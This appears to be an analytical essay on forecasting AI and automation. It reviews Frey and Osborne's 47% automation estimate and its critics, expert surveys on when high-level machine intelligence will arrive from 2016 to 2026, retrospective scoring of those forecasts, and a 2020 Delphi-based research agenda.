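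- Perception and manipulation: robots struggled to recognise and handle irregular objects in cluttered places such as homes.
- Creative intelligence: a program can easily produce something new, but programmers cannot state clearly enough what makes a new thing valuable.
- Social intelligence: programs could not respond well to people's emotions, and had failed to convince the judges of an annual Turing test competition.

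They thought machines were unlikely to replace people in work that depended heavily on any of these over the next decade or two.

### From 70 labels to 702 occupations

The estimate relies on O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. Frey and Osborne matched it to employment figures for 702 occupations, which covered 138 million jobs in 2010.

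1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose the occupations they were most confident about. They labelled 37 as automatable, including cashiers and taxi drivers, and 33 as not automatable, including surgeons and clergy.
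2. They chose nine O\*NET variables to represent the three obstacles. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to give all 702 a probability of being automatable.
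4. They added up the jobs in every occupation with a probability above 0.7. These made up 47% of employment, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19% had probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% had lower ones.

The model is a Gaussian process classifier. It treats each occupation as a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each variable, so that occupations with similar demands lie close together. It gives every point a score, f, and assumes that nearby points have similar scores. Each occupation labelled 1 pulls the scores around it up, and each one labelled 0 pulls them down. A formula then converts the score into a probability:

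P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. An occupation unlike any of the labelled ones gets a score near 0, because the model has no similar examples to base a score on.

Bookkeeping clerks, for example, had no label. Their work requires little originality or persuasion and seldom takes place in cramped spaces. The labelled occupations with similar demands probably included file clerks, credit clerks and data entry keyers, which the researchers had all marked as automatable. The model gave bookkeeping clerks a probability of 0.98, which corresponds to a score of about 3.9. Because the probability is above 0.7, all of the roughly 1.9 million US bookkeeping clerks count towards the 47%, contributing 1.4 percentage points.

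The model also revised some of the researchers' own labels, which Frey and Osborne treated as fallible. The researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable and surveyors as automatable, but the model estimated the probability of automation at 0.94 for waiters and 0.38 for surveyors. For six of the 70 labelled occupations, the model's probability fell on the opposite side of 50% from the label.

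Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. When comparing an occupation labelled automatable with one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. The figure was 83% for a simpler model in which each variable always pushes the probability in the same direction.

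This test shows that the labels followed a pattern the nine variables can capture, but not that the labels were right. If the researchers had overestimated how easily every driving job could be automated, for instance, a model that repeated the error would have scored well. The nine variables also leave out some reasons for employing people. Fashion models have a 0.98 probability of automation, although clients hire them for their appearance, which none of the variables measures.

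### What the 47% refers to

Frey and Osborne describe the high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They say they do not try to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated. That number would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. The model omits these factors and the new jobs that technology might create.

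The figure of 0.98 for bookkeeping clerks is therefore the model's probability that machines could do the whole occupation. It does not mean that a bookkeeper has a 98% chance of losing their job, or that machines could do 98% of the work. The 47% counts every job in occupations with a probability above 0.7, rather than averaging the probabilities, so it depends on the threshold Frey and Osborne chose. Delivery drivers and housekeeping cleaners both had 0.69, and a slightly lower threshold would have added all of them.

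The study is less clear about timing. The researchers labelled occupations by what existing equipment could do, but Frey and Osborne presented the result as a claim about the coming decades. They suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the most automatable occupations being automated first. The calculation doesn't support this reading, because no step in it involves a date. A job could be certain to become automatable eventually and still take fifty years to do so. In 2016, machine learning researchers gave dates for the full automation of labour, which is a different target because it covers every occupation.

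Many people nevertheless took the figure as a forecast of job losses. In 2015, Frey and Osborne helped the BBC build an online tool that let people look up the risk to their occupation. The tool was meant to improve public understanding of automation, according to REF 2021, a British assessment of university research. It was titled "Will a robot take your job?", a question Frey and Osborne had declined to answer in their study.

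### Occupations or tasks

The best-known objection is that machines take over tasks, while most occupations combine tasks of varying difficulty. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, also pointed out that people with the same job title do different things. By their figures, only 24% of US bookkeeping clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. The share is 4% among retail salespeople, whose occupation Frey and Osborne gave a 0.92 probability of being automatable.

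Arntz and colleagues used an international survey of adult skills in which workers reported what they did in their jobs. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation instead of asking experts for new labels. They estimated how these probabilities varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, then used the result to predict a separate probability for each worker. Only 9% of US workers had a probability of 70% or more.

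An invented example shows how the unit of analysis can change the count. Two occupations employ 100 people each, and the threshold is 0.7.

| Occupation | Workers' probabilities | Average | Jobs at risk, counted by occupation | Jobs at risk, counted by worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 at 0.90, 60 at 0.60 | 0.72 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 20 at 0.80, 80 at 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 | 20 |
| **Both** | | **0.66** | **100 of 200 (50%)** | **60 of 200 (30%)** |

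The last two columns describe the same people doing the same work. Counting by occupation treats the 60 people in A with varied work as if their work were average. It also misses the 20 people in B whose work is easy to automate, so counting by worker could in principle give the higher figure.

The gap was just as wide in other countries. Researchers who had applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to German occupations put 59% of jobs at risk, whereas Arntz and colleagues found 12%. Arntz and colleagues' estimates for 21 countries ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. Differences in the mix of industries and occupations explained little of this variation. Workers in the same industry or occupation did different tasks in different countries, which makes it hard to justify giving an occupation the same probability everywhere.

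Frey and Osborne replied in April 2018 with an article, *Automation and the future of work*, which the Institute for the Future of Work also published. By then they had to answer a second low estimate, from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that had commissioned Arntz and colleagues. Its newer study put 14% of jobs at high risk of automation and another 32% at a risk of between 50% and 70%. Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD had not published enough data to prove that variation within occupations could explain why its result differed from his. He said the OECD's argument depended on this point, but its paper did not contain "a single plot or figure" on it.

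The 9% estimate is open to a similar doubt. When Arntz and colleagues assigned Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the surveyed workers by occupation alone, most workers had either a very high or a very low probability, as in the original study. When they instead predicted the probabilities from workers' characteristics, the values moved towards the middle and few stayed above 70%. Real differences in people's tasks would have this effect. Regression also tends to have it, because the explanatory variables never explain everything, so the predictions nearly always vary less than the data behind them. The survey also recorded US occupations only in broad groups, so Arntz and colleagues had to infer which of several probabilities applied to each worker. They don't separate these effects, so it is unknown how much of the fall from 47% to 9% comes from the variety of people's work.

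Their model also includes workers' income, education and gender. Two people who do exactly the same tasks could therefore get different probabilities of automation because one earns more, even though a machine could replace either equally well.

Jobs that involve contact with other people can sometimes be automated. Frey and Osborne note that cashiers deal with customers face to face, yet self-service technology had largely replaced their work. Shops reorganised the job so that it no longer required conversation. Similarly, Kiva Systems put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that robots could navigate. Frey, Osborne and the researchers considered the possibility of such simplification when they labelled occupations, whereas a survey of the tasks people do now reflects only how work is currently organised.

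The objection is still strong. The labels required machines to be able to do every task in an occupation, and it is not obvious that they could do all the work of bookkeepers who spend part of the week questioning colleagues about missing receipts. Arntz and colleagues also cite research showing that workers adjusted to earlier computers mostly by changing what they did within their occupations. The 47% is best read as the share of jobs in occupations that resemble ones a group of researchers thought automatable in 2013. The 9% estimate depends on the same labels, so it corrects the counting without independently assessing what machines can do.

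### Two other economic approaches

In *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the machine learning researcher Tom Mitchell listed the features that make an individual task suitable for machine learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of data, clear feedback and some tolerance for error, and should not need long chains of reasoning or special dexterity. In 2018, they and Daniel Rock paid online workers to score about 18,000 O\*NET tasks against these criteria on a scale from 1 to 5.

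They found that almost every occupation had some suitable tasks and hardly any consisted entirely of them. This supports Arntz and colleagues and implies that firms would need to reorganise jobs to benefit much. The two rankings of occupations can differ sharply. Concierges came near the top for suitability, but Frey and Osborne's group had labelled them as not automatable. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's scores are also dated, because they describe the machine learning of 2017. Language models can now follow long chains of reasoning, and users can give them new tasks without first collecting a large set of examples.

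In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, also an economist, looked across the whole economy for signs that information technology was about to cause explosive growth. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily, firms use more of this capital as it gets cheaper, its share of income rises towards 100%, and growth accelerates. Otherwise, the parts of the economy that computers cannot improve take up a growing share of spending and hold growth back.

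The model gave Nordhaus several things to check in past data. Productivity growth should have been speeding up, but it was not. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that extending the trends put the explosion roughly a century away. His tests have an advantage over Frey and Osborne's estimate because they use measurements instead of opinions. But they can detect a technology only after firms have adopted it on a large scale, so they would miss a machine that could do half of all jobs if nobody had bought it yet.

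### Jobs since 2013

The 47% estimate would have been badly wrong as a forecast of mass unemployment within ten years. The United States had over 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013. Employment grew even in some occupations that Frey and Osborne rated highly automatable, including accountants and paralegals (both with a 0.94 probability of automation) and heavy truck drivers (0.79). But the number of telemarketers, who had one of the highest probabilities (0.99), fell by more than half.

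The evidence on generative AI (programs that produce text, images or computer code) is more recent and harder to interpret. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main studies.

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) | After generative AI spread, employment of US workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to others; older workers saw little effect |
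| Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) | Similar falls among young workers in Denmark, but no strong link to whether their own firms had adopted generative AI |
| Gimbel and colleagues (2025) | The overall mix of occupations, sorted by exposure to AI, was broadly stable |
| Davis (2026) | Employment in highly exposed US sectors had lagged behind the rest since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen |

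The cause of the fall among young workers is still disputed, because the Danish result suggests that something other than AI may explain part of it. Firms might be hiring fewer beginners for reasons that happen to affect office work most.

"Exposed" in these studies has a different meaning from "automatable" in Frey and Osborne's. Software developers are among the most exposed workers, but Frey and Osborne gave applications developers only a 0.042 probability of being automatable. They expected automation to affect mainly low-paid work in the near future, starting with transport, offices and factories, and to reach creative and social work much later. Generative AI has affected office work, as they predicted, but it has also reached programming, writing and illustration before robots could do most of the physical jobs on their list, which included roofing (0.90) and restaurant cooking (0.96).

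Frey and Osborne returned to the subject in 2023. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* they describe how computers could now infer rules from the data people leave online, so programmers no longer had to foresee every situation. But they still saw the same three obstacles to automation. In an article for the University of Oxford they wrote that many jobs would be automated, "but not because of the latest wave of Generative AI". Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs", because it is unclear what a program should optimise for if the aim is something entirely new. He and Osborne also thought that AI still worked best in structured places such as automated warehouses. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, they expected that firms would for the time being use generative AI for work where mistakes do little harm, such as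 customer service.

Frey and Osborne's point about physical surroundings has held up better than their point about originality. They gave both mathematicians and application developers a probability of automation below 0.05, but language models have since proved new mathematical results and written much of the code in some commercial software. Frey and Osborne made an exception for major breakthroughs but didn't define them, so it is hard to say what would have proved the forecast wrong.

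### Why employment figures cannot settle the question

Employment can stay high in an occupation that machines can do. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several US cities, which is good evidence that a machine can do at least the driving. Most taxi drivers there still compete with them because the companies have a limited number of cars and need permission to operate. Firms may also not buy machines that cost more than workers. Automation can even raise employment if it lowers the price of a service and customers buy so much more that firms need extra people for the remaining tasks.

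Employment can also fall without automation. Telemarketers lost work partly because people stopped answering calls from unknown numbers and regulators restricted such calls. The fall in telemarketing employment is consistent with Frey and Osborne's prediction, but it doesn't show that a machine could do the job.

A more direct test would give machines all the tasks of an occupation and compare their results with those of competent workers, whatever the machines cost. One success would show that the occupation was automatable, while a failure would show only that it was not automatable yet. Because the probabilities have no deadline, a success would count against a low probability, but no number of failures could prove a high one wrong. If "a decade or two" counts as a deadline, it runs out in 2033.

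The distinction between what machines can do and what happens to jobs also matters for newer forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability. The economists still expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62%, and the economy to grow by 3.5% a year. Across all the expert groups in the survey, most of the disagreement about the long-run economy was about the effects of highly capable AI rather than how soon it would exist, so even an accurate estimate of the share of automatable jobs would not have resolved it.

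## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations machines could take over, but did not calculate when. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do each of 32 specific tasks, several jobs, and eventually everything. The researchers expected 20 of the tasks to be possible within ten years. Those ten years are over, so we can now check many of the forecasts, which we can do for few earlier surveys of human-level AI.

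### Who answered

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. These respondents all came from one list, whereas Müller and Bostrom had pooled four groups with very different response rates. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to open it.

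Each person received a random selection of questions, including questions about four of the 32 tasks, so each task had only 24 to 52 estimates. Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

To check for bias, "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" compares the respondents with 399 randomly chosen researchers who had not replied. It describes the differences as small, but the non-respondents had spent longer in the field (an average of 11.1 years, against 8.6) and had about two thirds more citations. The sample therefore leans towards junior researchers. This probably had little effect on the forecast dates, since neither seniority nor citations helped to predict when a person expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

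Forecasts varied with the region where respondents took their first degree. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years among those who had studied in Asia and within 74 years among those who had studied in North America. All of them published at the same conferences, so differences in technical knowledge cannot easily explain the 44-year gap. Respondents also seem not to have known how much they disagreed. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

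### The definition and the main result

In this survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks' inherent advantages for humans, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether they would be adopted. Müller and Bostrom's definition had required only that machines could carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

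The averaged curves give HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). Machines could not do every task in 2025, which is consistent with a 10% forecast. Other dates are also cited from the same survey. The median among respondents who had to name a year was 40 years, which gives 2056 or 2057, and a reanalysis that combined the curves differently gives 2058.

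Respondents also estimated how likely machines were to become vastly better than people at all professions after HLMI. The median answers were 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median for thirty years was also 50% among the most-cited authors, but 75% among all respondents. The 2016 result is another reason to think that participants from the AGI conferences had raised the overall median in that earlier survey.

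### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents answered questions about occupations instead of the HLMI question. They estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and finally estimated when labour would be fully automated. The table shows the plain medians. The last column comes from respondents who estimated probabilities instead of years.

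| Target | 10% chance in | 50% chance in | 90% chance in | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 15 years | 40 years | 100 years | 10% |
| AI researcher's job | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1% |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 50 years | 90 years | 200 years | 0.01% |

The gap is even wider in the averaged curves, at 45 years for HLMI and about 120 for full automation. Yet full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can do every occupation that way too. In the medians, HLMI even comes ten years before machines could do the job of an AI researcher.

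Grace ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023 and found the same pattern. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports on those rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write that they do not know what causes it. They point out that people are asked about full automation only after considering particular occupations. By then respondents have just thought about surgery and about a job they chose because it would be hard to automate, whereas the phrase "every task" in the HLMI question brings no example to mind. In the later rounds, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference seems too small to explain a gap of decades.

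It isn't clear which answer deserves more trust. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of difficulties they would otherwise overlook, or it may fix their attention on the hardest case. A one-in-ten-thousand chance within twenty years is also a very confident forecast for a technology with this record. But quoting only 2061 leaves out the less optimistic answer.

Sarma and colleagues cite the gap, 69 years in 2023, as a framing effect, but they quote Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI alongside it. Under that definition, much of the gap would be expected, because a machine that can do most professions may be far from doing them all.

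Grace and colleagues also tried an indirect method that Robin Hanson had used. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone had worked for ten years and thought the area had covered a fifth of the distance, the rest would take another forty years at the same pace. In the 2023 survey, this method gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation.

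### Naming a year or naming a probability

Half the respondents named the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The two sets of answers should agree, but for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), people who named years put the 50% point 40 years away, while people who gave probabilities put the chance within 40 years at 30%.

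The effect was larger when the task was writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades. Respondents who named years gave a machine a 50% chance of writing one within 7 years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at 25% within 10 years and 50% within 20.

AI Impacts reports that people consistently give later forecasts when asked how likely something is within a given number of years than when asked how many years it will take to reach a given probability. The published medians show this tendency, but with exceptions. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer from people asked for years put the 50% point at exactly ten years. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance within ten years was below 50% for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three.

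The effect on HLMI forecasts persisted in 2023, when respondents who named years put a 50% chance 17 years away and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which question produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the answers to both. This made their combined date later than if they had asked only for years, as Müller and Bostrom did. The fairest comparison with the earlier survey's 2040 is 2056 or 2057, though that date is for a harder target.

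### Levermore's scoring of the 32 tasks

The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading, well-funded laboratory could get an AI to do it within a year, even if no laboratory chose to. Respondents expected AI to play Angry Birds at a superhuman level first, in 3 years, and to produce publishable mathematical research last, in 43 years.

Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, by looking for public evidence that an AI had done each task. Because "feasible" meant achievable within a year, he compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He used only the medians from respondents who had named years, and rounded each forecast down to the last probability reached by that point. For speech transcription, the medians were a 10% chance within 5 years and 50% within 10, so he counted the forecast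 as 10%. He judged that machines could do it, so the squared error was (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81.

The same steps for all 32 tasks give these totals.

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Achieved | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| **All** | **32** | **10** | **6.80** |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore also made a rougher estimate, without the rounding, that the experts had expected about nine successes, compared with the ten he found. He concluded that they had done fairly well. Their score would have been 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

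The score is less impressive when compared with a simpler forecast. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The rounding explains part of this, since it turns many forecasts of perhaps 15% or 30% into 10%. Levermore also reassigned the forecasts to tasks at random and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest. He tried only one reassignment, though, and the average over all possible ones is about 0.27, so the experts had some idea of the order, but less than his comparison suggests.

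Levermore called his judgements somewhat subjective and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 successes. He could count only what laboratories had made public, and a task may be feasible even if no one has done it. He also had no evidence that people who forecast well over five years also forecast well over forty.

A second assessment was stricter. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, their report on a 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues counted only two tasks from the 2016 survey as publicly achieved by January 2022, whereas the 2016 answers implied about four. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and both assessments rest on few events.

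One of the two milestones was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games. Zhang and colleagues counted this as achieved because DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark in 2020, but in 2023 Levermore marked it as not achieved. The forecast date also depends on how the 2016 answers are combined. Averaging the curves puts the 50% year at 2025, while Zhang and colleagues took medians of the curves' parameters and got late 2033. If Agent57 counts, the forecast was about five years too late by the first method and more than thirteen by the second.

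### The tasks after ten years

For each of 13 tasks, the table gives the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how one reads the wording.

| Task | 50% year | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | No | Missed its date by more than three years |
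| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes | Met on time: the program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No | Missed its date: robots shown in 2024 and 2025 were slower than people |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | No | Disputed: DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but the best players could still beat it |
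| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | Yes | Met early |
| Write readable code for a simple algorithm, given examples | 2024 | Yes | Met early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | No | Met for most widely used languages, though the exact year is unclear |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No | Missed its date |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | No | Disputed: Agent57 may have done it in 2020 |
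| Write a history essay that earns high school grades | 2026 | No | Met early, unless it must also pass detectors of AI writing |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | No | Disputed: AI songs have reached smaller American charts |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | No | Met about 25 years early |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | No | Disputed: models prove new theorems, but people often choose the problems |

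The Putnam forecast had the largest clear error. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The result is self-reported, but the margin over the best student is wide. By 2019, a new sample of researchers had already put the date 29 years earlier than the 2016 respondents did.

Levermore observed that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics. The table shows the same pattern, with mathematics also progressing faster than expected. The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a program matched the best mathematics students, but the mathematics milestone came first. Herbert Simon had judged this better in 1960, when he expected hands and eyes to be harder to replace than calculation.

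Errors in opposite directions also help explain why the expected number of successes, nine, was close to the actual number, ten. A forecaster who is too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about language can still get the total about right. The total is of little use to someone planning a warehouse or a school, who needs accurate forecasts for specific tasks.

A missed date may reflect a lack of investment rather than the difficulty of the task. Angry Birds, for instance, has attracted much less money than language models. The survey also asked only when tasks would be feasible, and nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked in their own survey when AI would publicly achieve each task. Those forecasts are easier to check, but they require respondents to predict what laboratories will choose to work on.

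### Other surveys from 2017 to 2019

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, asked a wider group of experts an almost identical HLMI question in 2017. According to Grace and colleagues, the median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Their own survey's median was 2057, and they conclude that machine learning researchers did not hold unusual views. The comparison supports their conclusion, though differences of a few years mean little when respondents from different continents differ by 44 years.

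In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee asked people at three AI conferences when machines would be able to do various shares of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought machines could already do about a fifth of these tasks, and gave an even chance that they could do 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. By these estimates, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. A forecast of when machines will be able to do "every task" therefore depends heavily on the few that prove hardest.

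Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML conferences. The combined forecast from the 289 usable answers was a 50% chance that, by 2060, machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 answers, combined in the same way, gave 2058.

Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that opinions were stable. But the 2019 target was easier, because it left out up to a tenth of tasks and compared machines with a median worker. Its date should therefore have been earlier, so either respondents had become slightly more pessimistic or they paid little attention to the definition.

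They also wrote to the original 352 respondents and compared the answers of 49 people who answered the original HLMI question both times. Over three years, this group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, which put HLMI eleven years further away. The change was not statistically significant, and people who had studied in Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were less likely to reply. Still, there was no sign that the group had come to expect HLMI sooner.

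### How the dates moved after 2022

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey with almost identical questions, so its results are easier to compare than those from 2019. Two more rounds followed, in October 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 round in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives them.

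| Survey held | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then became thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months. The 2023 survey also included authors from four more conferences and journals, but Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were similar to those of the original groups, so the change of sample does not explain the shift. By the end of 2024, the expected wait for HLMI had fallen from 45 years to 18.

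That one more year of progress brought the forecast date for HLMI thirteen years closer suggests that the date given in 2022 had little basis. ChatGPT was a striking product, but researchers had known for two years that language models were improving quickly. The dates given in 2023 and 2024 could move as far again, in either direction.

Of 18 specific tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, 15 had later dates in the new rounds than in 2016, even though the HLMI date was earlier. Some of these delays were automatic, since a task that people in 2016 expected by 2020 must get a later date if people in 2023 think it remains undone. But the 2023 survey also included tasks that AI had arguably achieved, and its respondents as a group still put victory at the World Series of Poker in the future, four years after Pluribus. They may have taken the task to mean winning the actual tournament, or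 they may not have followed poker research.

The response rate also fell, from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic groups had replied at similar rates, which makes bias by age or region less likely but doesn't rule out a difference in opinions. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new systems before anyone else, are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less in the places where the organisers collect names.

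### The forecasting panel of 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent opinions, from April and May of that year. They come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

The panel's definition of AGI differs from HLMI in several ways.

| | HLMI in the surveys since 2016 | AGI in the 2026 panel |
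|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, physical work included | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile |
| Cost | Lower than a person's | Up to five times a person's |
| Availability | Feasible | On sale |
| Resolution | None given | More than half the panel agrees that it exists |

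The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, so they are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts survey's 2042. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a 62.5% chance if AGI is assumed to arrive this century, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Under that assumption, the experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

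The panel therefore gave a later date than the 2024 respondents did for a target that leaves out physical work. The requirement that AGI be on sale and better than a strong professional and the wait for half the panel to agree may each explain some of the difference. The two groups also consist of different people, and we cannot separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the groups because nobody asked both groups both questions.

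Researchers give very different answers when the definition is looser. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22% of 103 researchers said that AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, already existed. The sample is small and may have been self-selected, but few of those people could have said that HLMI, as the 2016 survey defined it, already existed.

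The institute also asks for forecasts that can be checked within months. Its panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides the measurements. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

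## The research agenda of 2020 and why none came earlier

By 2020 forecasters had polled AI experts, extended trends and estimated which jobs machines could do, but nobody had published a list of the questions to tackle next or the methods to use. Ross Gruetzemacher and four colleagues wrote what they believed was the first, *Forecasting AI Progress*. They based it on a Delphi study in which experts proposed and rated research topics instead of predicting dates. Researchers in other fields, including kidney medicine and art therapy, had set agendas this way since at least 2005, when a Delphi study produced one for school counselling.

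### A panel of fifteen

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for people with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting and found only 32 to invite. Fifteen took part: five academics, four people from industry, four from nonprofits and two from governments. Five of the fifteen had published nothing on the subject but had helped to build forecasting platforms such as prediction markets. All 17 people who did not take part had published on it, so the panel leaned towards practitioners.

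In the first round the participants wrote down the questions and methods they thought researchers should prioritise. The organisers merged the answers into 39 questions and 29 methods and put them in a shared document for anonymous discussion, which drew two minor comments. Twelve participants then scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. Unlike in a conventional Delphi study, they did not revise their scores after seeing everyone else's. Because of a copying error, they did not score the question of which forecasting targets matter most.

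The table gives the mean scores for some of the items.

| Item | Importance | Feasibility | Ratings of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | | | |
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 | 8 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 | 8 |
| Which targets matter for practical, near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 | 11 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 | 9 |
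| How to build a broader discipline for measuring AI | 3.00 | 3.09 | 8 |
| **Methods** | | | |
| Hybrid methods (statistics combined with judgment) | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Combining results into metrics for comparison with people | 4.20 | 3.60 | 5 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Literature review | 3.88 | 4.43 | 8 |
| Delphi studies | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
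| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |

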